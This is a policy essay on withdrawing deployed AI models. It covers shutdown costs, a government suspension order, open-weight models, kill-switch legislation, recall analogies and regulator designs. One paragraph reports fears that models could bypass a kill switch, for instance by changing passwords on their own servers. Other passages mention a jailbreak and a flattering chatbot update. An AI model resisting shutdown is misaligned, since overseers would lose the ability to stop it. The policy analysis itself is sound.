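The costs of a withdrawal start immediately and fall on people who can complain, whereas the harm it is meant to prevent might never have happened. Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping a model offline costs $100 million a week and that a disaster would cost $10 billion. The withdrawal is worth its cost only if each week offline lowers the chance of the disaster by more than one percentage point. Nobody can estimate that chance so precisely, so people who argue from the cost have the firmer number. If the cost fell to $20 million a week, the reduction would only have to exceed 0.2 points, and it would be reasonable to act on much weaker evidence.

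Fear of a withdrawal could also affect what companies release. Four days after the order, Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model because a similar order could cost it billions in revenue. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public about three weeks later, so any hesitation was brief.

### What softens a withdrawal

| Measure | How it lowers the cost | Was it present in June 2026? |
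|---|---|---|
| Notice | Customers can test a replacement first | No. Anthropic had about 90 minutes, and customers had no warning |
| Fallback to an earlier model | Work continues at lower quality | Yes. Opus 4.8 kept running, though programmers might have to switch to it themselves |
| Exemptions for critical services | The users with most to lose keep access | Not at first. More than 100 organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June |
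| Contract with a second supplier | Customers can move their requests elsewhere | Only for customers who had arranged one |

Advance notice works well when a model is being retired, but badly when it is being withdrawn as dangerous, because attackers get a last chance to use it. A fallback model needs no warning, and having Opus 4.8 as the fallback probably did more than anything else to limit the damage in June. Exemptions can also take effect immediately, but only if someone has drawn up the list beforehand, as O'Brien and colleagues recommended. In June, defenders had to wait two weeks after the order for Commerce to approve its list.

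A second supplier helps only if the same decision doesn't affect both. Because of the limits on GPT-5.6 in late June, a customer with contracts at both OpenAI and Anthropic could have been unable to use either company's best new model. An open-weight model avoids this problem because it runs on the customer's own computers, which also makes it nearly impossible to withdraw. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, has urged customers around the world to use such models so that they can "control their fate".

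### Models nobody can recall

According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the model is within one generation of the leading American models by independent measures. On 27 July Moonshot released the weights for anyone to download, so no one can withdraw the model now.

Theft has the same effect on a hosted model, except that the developer may not know it has happened. Switching the model off for customers doesn't stop the thief, who can run the stolen weights on other machines. It may help the thief if defenders lose a model that could have found the same flaws first. A developer that suspects theft therefore has a reason to keep the model available to trusted defenders, even if it cuts off everyone else.

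A rival's model can also fill the gap. The day after the June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised borderless access. The Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser consider these releases a response to American policy. The timing and the advertising may have been, but Z.ai must have started training its model before the order.

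A substitute makes a withdrawal ineffective only if it matches the withdrawn model's dangerous ability, which its overall ranking doesn't show. Anthropic says other models could already find the kind of flaw in Amazon's report. If that is right, and that kind of flaw was the government's only concern, suspending Fable 5 achieved little.

A temporary gap can still be useful. The official who spoke to Axios in June wanted a few weeks to strengthen the government's own systems. Kimi K3's weights came out 45 days after the order, so even if that model had been a full substitute, its release would not have cut those weeks short.

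### What Washington can still do about open weights

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish a model's weights, but argues that export controls can still work, though "only at the right chokepoints". *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech. Vagle thinks any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections anyway.

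Export law has so far done little to restrict open-weight models. The export rule for model weights did not cover them because nobody can practically contain them after publication, according to an article in Tech Policy Press. The Commerce Department has therefore used export law on models that a company could still switch off.

The government can still try to limit the computing power that people need to run the weights. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict China's remote access to advanced computing power (Kurland, 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*). Such a rule could make it harder to serve a large open model to millions of people or to train its successor. It would do little to limit the use of a model like gpt-oss-120b, which runs on a single processor.

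Companies that host open-weight models for others can refuse to serve a dangerous one or block abusive customers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which calls for Washington to abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims, argues that firms providing access to models are often best positioned to act. These measures would stop casual users more reliably than they would stop a government with its own data centre.

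Governments can also put pressure on the publishers. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) predicted that the Trump administration would add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms generally need a licence to supply. Beijing was apparently considering its own export restrictions that would cover open-weight models. Either step might discourage future releases but would not remove copies people have already downloaded.

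The most useful time to act is therefore before publication. Another article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that their developers should reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level, as should developers of closed models. A developer that finds a serious danger before publication can still withhold the weights.

### Is an off-switch itself a danger?

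The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to shut down their hosted models. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece, calls this ability a backdoor, a weakness that engineers build in on purpose and attackers then try to exploit. The US National Security Agency developed the Clipper Chip in 1993 to encrypt communications while guaranteeing the government access to them. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let others exploit the same access.

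The piece concedes that the Clipper Chip endangered people's secrets, whereas a kill switch would endanger the availability of AI systems. That could still be serious if banks, power grids and water systems come to depend on AI agents, because anyone who gained control of the switch could disrupt all of them.

The comparison is also weaker because the Clipper Chip gave the government its own means of access, while under the bill officials would send an order to the company, whose staff would carry it out. Developers can already switch off their hosted models, as Anthropic did in June, so attackers have this target with or without a new law.

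The danger would grow if companies automated the shutdown. An attacker who knew the 3% complaint limit in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario could take the model offline by sending enough false complaints.

It is also hard to build a single switch that shuts a model down everywhere. Claude runs on Anthropic's own platforms and three other companies' clouds, and a shutdown has to reach all of them. Anthropic's September 2025 routing fix took 12 days to reach its own platforms and only one of those clouds. A shutdown should be faster, because refusing requests is much simpler than repairing the software that answers them. But if the command misses one cloud, the model keeps running there, so somebody has to check each one.

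A model might also interfere with its own shutdown. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports concerns that models may one day be able to bypass a kill switch. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes an AI that changes the passwords on its own servers, but dismisses the idea as science fiction and a bad basis for policy. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the shutdown controls on machines the model can't reach and making sure they can still cut the network or the power.

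The best reply to these objections is that a developer doesn't need a single switch. DW explains that a shutdown would mean throttling or disabling several technical processes, and O'Brien and colleagues' measures work similarly. One team can control rate limits, another can disable features, and each cloud can have separate credentials. Someone who steals one set of credentials can then cause only a partial outage. But a complete shutdown takes longer because more people have to act.

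Every rollback and retirement also gives developers practice in moving users from one model to another. The GPT-4o rollback took a full day, and it is much better to discover a delay like that during an ordinary update than during an attack.

### When a withdrawal reduces risk

A withdrawal is most likely to reduce risk if the developer hosts every working copy, no close substitute has the same dangerous ability, and the harm grows with continued use. In the invented example, if half of the danger moved to another model, the withdrawn model would have to pose twice the risk, two percentage points a week, to justify the same $100 million.

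The flattering version of GPT-4o met all three conditions. OpenAI controlled it, each further conversation could do more harm, and few users would have sought out another misleading chatbot. Gemma failed the first condition because many people had downloaded copies that Google didn't control.

Fable 5 clearly met the first condition in June, unless someone had secretly stolen the weights. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether it met the second. Whether it met the third depends on the kind of misuse. A hacker needs the model again for each new target, so cutting off access keeps preventing harm, but someone who had already obtained the one pathogen design they wanted would no longer need the model.

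## How does a government order differ from a developer's own rollback?

OpenAI rolled back the flattering version of GPT-4o because it had concluded that the update was bad. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it couldn't otherwise obey an order from the Commerce Department. The table compares these two decisions with Article 93 of the EU's AI Act and the emergency power in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, two government powers that nobody has used yet.

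| | OpenAI's rollback, April 2025 | Commerce order, June 2026 | Article 93 | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start it | OpenAI | Commerce Department | European Commission | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Evidence needed | Whatever convinces OpenAI | Unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will get the model | Enough to make the measure "necessary and appropriate" | A covered incident that has already occurred |
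| Speed | First fix after 3 days, full rollback after 5 | About 90 minutes to comply | Normally at least 10 working days to respond | As soon as practicable |
| Reach | ChatGPT users worldwide | Foreign nationals by law, everyone in practice | The EU market | From one account to the whole system |
| Notice to users | None beforehand | None required | None required | Company must explain the order's effect on them where practicable |
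| Published reasons | Two explanations within a week | None, though the press obtained the letter | Exact grounds go to the developer | Report to Congress |
| Appeal | None | To the bureau within 45 days, with limited court review | EU Court of Justice | Homeland Security within 48 hours, appeals court within 60 days |
| Condition for return | A version OpenAI considers repaired | A licence, or a decision to lift the controls | None set | None set |

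None of the three government procedures specifies in advance what a company must do to get its model back. OpenAI didn't have this problem, because it set its own condition and could judge when it had met that condition.

### Appealing to the same department

To grant an appeal against the June order, an official would have had to overrule his own superior. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, the export rules on appeals, gives a company 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary who runs the bureau. He must decide "within a reasonable time", and the order stays in force unless he agrees to suspend it. In June the Under Secretary was Jeffrey Kessler, and his superior, Commerce Secretary Lutnick, had signed the letter to Anthropic.

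The courts offer less protection than usual because Title 50 of the US Code exempts export-control decisions from the law that normally lets judges strike down an agency's arbitrary decisions. A company can still argue that the agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it generally can't win by showing that the decision was unreasonable. In the separate dispute with the Pentagon, a judge did find one of the supply-chain designations arbitrary. If an export decision relies on classified information, the government may also show it to the judge but not to the company.

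### Knowledge and incentives

A developer can read its own logs and try a small remedy before a large one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Commerce could require a licence for Fable 5 or ask Anthropic for a fix, but it couldn't build a filter itself because it didn't run the model.

Officials also need a source of technical judgement. At a House hearing in July, Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risk. When lawmakers asked if his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing center, according to S&P Global (2026). By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers had praised Fable 5's safeguards. Both accounts could be true if the researchers thought the safeguards were good but still saw too great a risk from foreign intelligence services. The public can't tell, because Commerce hasn't published an assessment.

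Kessler also told the committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required. Liccardo's office (2026) had asked about a review in June. A review might have slowed the order, but it would have given other departments a chance to question the evidence before millions of people lost access.

The expertise problem could be worse under the AI Kill Switch Act, which relies on CISA, the cybersecurity agency. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. In June 2026 the agency still had no Senate-confirmed leader. The bill would also give a company 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it, so the developer could know about a dangerous failure two weeks before the officials who have the power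 to stop the model.

But a developer that knows more still has a reason to wait for better evidence. It loses revenue and customers when it stops a model, while much of the harm from leaving the model online may fall on others. OpenAI could fall back on an earlier version of GPT-4o, but the decision would be much harder for a developer whose newest model brings in most of its revenue.

An official loses no sales by ordering a shutdown, but may be blamed if a disaster follows a decision not to order one. This encourages caution, sometimes too much. Officials can also be too lenient, particularly when the company has influential friends. The Brennan Center cites media reports that David Sacks, who was no longer the White House's AI czar, helped delay the June executive order and dropped his opposition after the maximum review period was cut from 90 days to 30. It also notes that some AI developers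 made large donations to Trump or to projects connected with him while they were seeking exemptions from regulation.

### What a government can add

A government can force a company to act when it refuses to do so voluntarily. It can also use intelligence that a developer doesn't have, such as evidence that a foreign service has found a way to access a model. And it can apply the same rule to all companies at once, at least within one country, so they can't use the excuse that their competitors would carry on.

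The June order bound only Anthropic, so it left that excuse in place. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy in private letters to individual companies. Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler answered that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more national security.

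Developers can also favour some users over others, as Anthropic's hidden limits on AI researchers showed. But customers can protest or switch suppliers, whereas a company that ignores a government order may face prosecution.

A national government also answers mainly to its own citizens, although the people who lose a model may live anywhere. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes a presidential memorandum, signed a week before the order, that called for contracts or other measures to prevent any company from disabling an AI system that American national security staff depended on without the government's approval. The order then made Anthropic cut off allied governments, some of which were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, concluded that a country dependent on foreign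 technology can be "unplugged overnight".

### When a request carries a threat

Many government interventions fall between an order and a company's free decision. Officials ask the company to act, and both sides know that an order may follow if it refuses. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 was one such case. Kessler made the threat fairly explicit in July, when he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process in the June executive order.

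A company can rationally agree to a government request to delay a model even if it is certain that the model is safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a two-week delay would cost the company $50 million and an order taking the model offline would cost it $500 million. If agreeing would prevent the order, the delay is cheaper once the company thinks the chance of an order is above 10%. Outsiders can therefore infer little from the company's agreement about how dangerous the model is. Each order the government issues also makes the next company more likely to agree.

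The arrangement is quick, and it lets the two sides settle on something narrower than a ban. OpenAI could keep supplying its partners while it waited, whereas Anthropic had to cut off everyone. But a company that receives a request has no order to appeal, and the terms may be vague. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter that partly restored Mythos 5 mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, but gave no details.

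### How product recalls handle the same problem

American product recalls also combine company action with legal pressure, but they follow published rules. When a manufacturer finds a contaminated batch of medicine, it usually starts the recall itself, sometimes after a request from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA can't order a recall of most medicines, but it can warn the public and go to court to have the medicine seized or its sale stopped. It has stronger recall powers over some products, including vaccines and medical devices.

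The FDA, not the manufacturer, grades the danger:

- Class I means a reasonable probability of serious harm or death.
- Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm.
- Class III means the product is unlikely to harm anyone's health.

The company notifies its customers and checks that they have acted. The FDA ends the recall when the company has made all reasonable efforts and it is reasonable to assume that the product has been removed or corrected.

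Regulators have a stronger legal power in reserve for cars. A carmaker that identifies a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days, notify owners and offer a free remedy. If the company denies the defect, NHTSA can investigate, hear its arguments and order a recall, which the company can challenge in court. The legal test is whether the defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety, and NHTSA doesn't use the FDA's three classes. Carmakers report for six quarters on how many cars they have repaired, but an owner who missed the notice can usually still get the repair free for up to 15 years after the car's first sale.

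Under similar rules for AI, Anthropic would have had to report the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found, and an agency would have graded it. The government would presumably have argued for something like Class I and Anthropic for Class III, but the argument would have been about a published definition. The agency could have closed the case after testing Anthropic's new filter. The severity scale that Anthropic and its partners are drafting could supply the definition, but if they also did the grading, they would be doing a job that the FDA doesn't leave to drug companies.

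The comparison with a product recall fails in several ways when a company can switch off its product remotely. A recalled car still runs, so its owner can keep driving it until a garage can repair it. A suspended model stops working for everyone at once, so a mistaken order does more damage from the start. Every copy of a model's weights is also the same, so there is no bad batch to remove, although the developer can add safeguards for some users or subjects.

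It is also harder to tell when the problem is over with an AI model. A carmaker can count repaired cars, but a developer can apply a new filter to every request within days and still not know if it works. The same question arose after Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States in December 2023 to strengthen the checks on drivers using its Autopilot system, mainly through a remote software update. Four months later NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update was adequate, partly because updated cars had crashed. Filters have the added problem that people will deliberately look for ways around them.

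Publishing the reasons for an order also carries a risk. Unlike a notice about weak brakes, a detailed description of a jailbreak can make the problem worse by showing attackers what to try. This is a good argument for withholding the technique until the developer has fixed the flaw, but not for withholding the legal standard, the severity grade or the steps a company must take to restore its model.

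### Leaving the decision to the developer

In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026), a policy analyst at the James Madison Institute, argues for voluntary government testing without the power to block releases. Loesel wants developers to keep giving CAISI their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done since 2024. This would give officials a few weeks to prepare for new dangers and would not require a new law.

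His main fear is that an approval power would become political leverage. He warns that an administration might start by asking for protection against cyberattacks and later ask a company to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. China's registration system was fairly light at first, he says, but became a licensing system once regulators began to withhold approval until models met political requirements.

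The weakness of his plan is that a developer could hear CAISI's warning and release the model anyway. The risk of lawsuits and a damaged reputation might deter a careful company, but that risk offers little protection against one that underestimates the danger or needs the revenue to survive. Loesel wrote in May, and his argument became weaker in June, when Washington used an older law to gain leverage over Anthropic even though it had no formal approval system.

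### Giving a ministry the switch

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the decision to a cabinet secretary. Computer Weekly reports that in May 2026 the British Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment that would let the government turn off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency. A ministry can use secret intelligence and act within hours, which matters if a model is already helping someone attack a power grid.

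The politicians in charge could also use the switch against a company they dislike, or spare one they favour. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* calls it "the catch" that the Trump administration would decide when to use the bill's power. Supporters can reply that ministers, unlike a company's managers, answer to voters and legislators, and that Congress would get a report on every order. But under the bill, freedom-of-information laws would not cover nonpublic information that companies submit, so the public might learn little from the process.

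The reply is convincing for a real emergency but much weaker for an order that outlasts it. An automatic expiry date, which the bill lacks, would make officials justify keeping the model offline.

### Creating an independent regulator

The Brennan Center wants Congress to act, noting that only Congress can establish and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them. Rozenshtein wants lawmakers to set meaningful standards and a defined process if the federal government is going to switch models on and off. A specialist agency could build up expertise that a ministry might lose with each change of government. It could also treat similar models from different companies alike.

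Legal independence may not protect a regulator from political pressure, however. In 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees recalls of many household goods and was designed to be independent of the White House. An AI regulator could face the same pressure, and it would have to compete with AI companies for staff. Defenders can point out that published standards remain useful even if the regulator's leaders change. A company or a judge could compare a decision with the standard and with earlier cases, which nobody could do with the June letter.

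### Amodei's proposal

On 10 June 2026, two days before the Commerce order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government be able to block or reverse a model's release if outside tests showed an unacceptable risk. Qualified third parties would test models for their ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, for loss of control, and for automated research that could speed up the other dangers. Amodei compares powerful models to aircraft, which must pass safety checks before carrying passengers. He also wants protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

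Under Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), an agency could intervene if a developer hadn't completed the required reports, or if the evaluator was unqualified, wasn't independent enough, or lacked time or access. It could also intervene if the developer's own risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe with the safeguards switched on. Possible penalties include fines and a ban on further releases. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use.

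The framework offers several limits on the agency that lawmakers could combine. The agency might have to ask a court to impose each penalty. In an emergency it could act first, but the measure would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Lawmakers could also forbid the agency to act on its own estimate of the danger, and require it to hold equally capable models to the same standard. Together these limits would address most of the complaints about the June order.

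Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Anthropic's proposed rules would cover only developers whose models need more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Small companies would be exempt, which is a fair answer to the accusation where they are concerned. A growing rival would still come under the rules just as it became a serious competitor, but by then its models could be dangerous too.

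The more serious objection is that the proposal depends on good evaluators, and Anthropic concedes that there isn't yet a mature field of them. A developer could also look for the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators on the rigour of their published reasoning and assign highly rated ones at random in important cases. Random assignment would work better than letting developers choose, but it wouldn't resolve an ambiguous test. Even a rigorous evaluator may find that a model could help someone build a weapon without being able to say how likely that is.

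The proposal could also have delayed the government's response in the June case. According to Anthropic, the outside testers who examined Fable 5 before its launch found no universal jailbreak. If they had also judged the remaining risk acceptable, an agency that could act only on evaluators' findings would have had no ground for suspending the model when Amazon's report arrived. People who think the jailbreak was trivial would consider that the right outcome. But if the government had secret evidence of a foreign threat, it would have had to wait for a new evaluation. The framework allows for a government evaluator with security clearance, which could shorten that wait, but this would return part of the judgement to the government that the proposal is meant to restrain.
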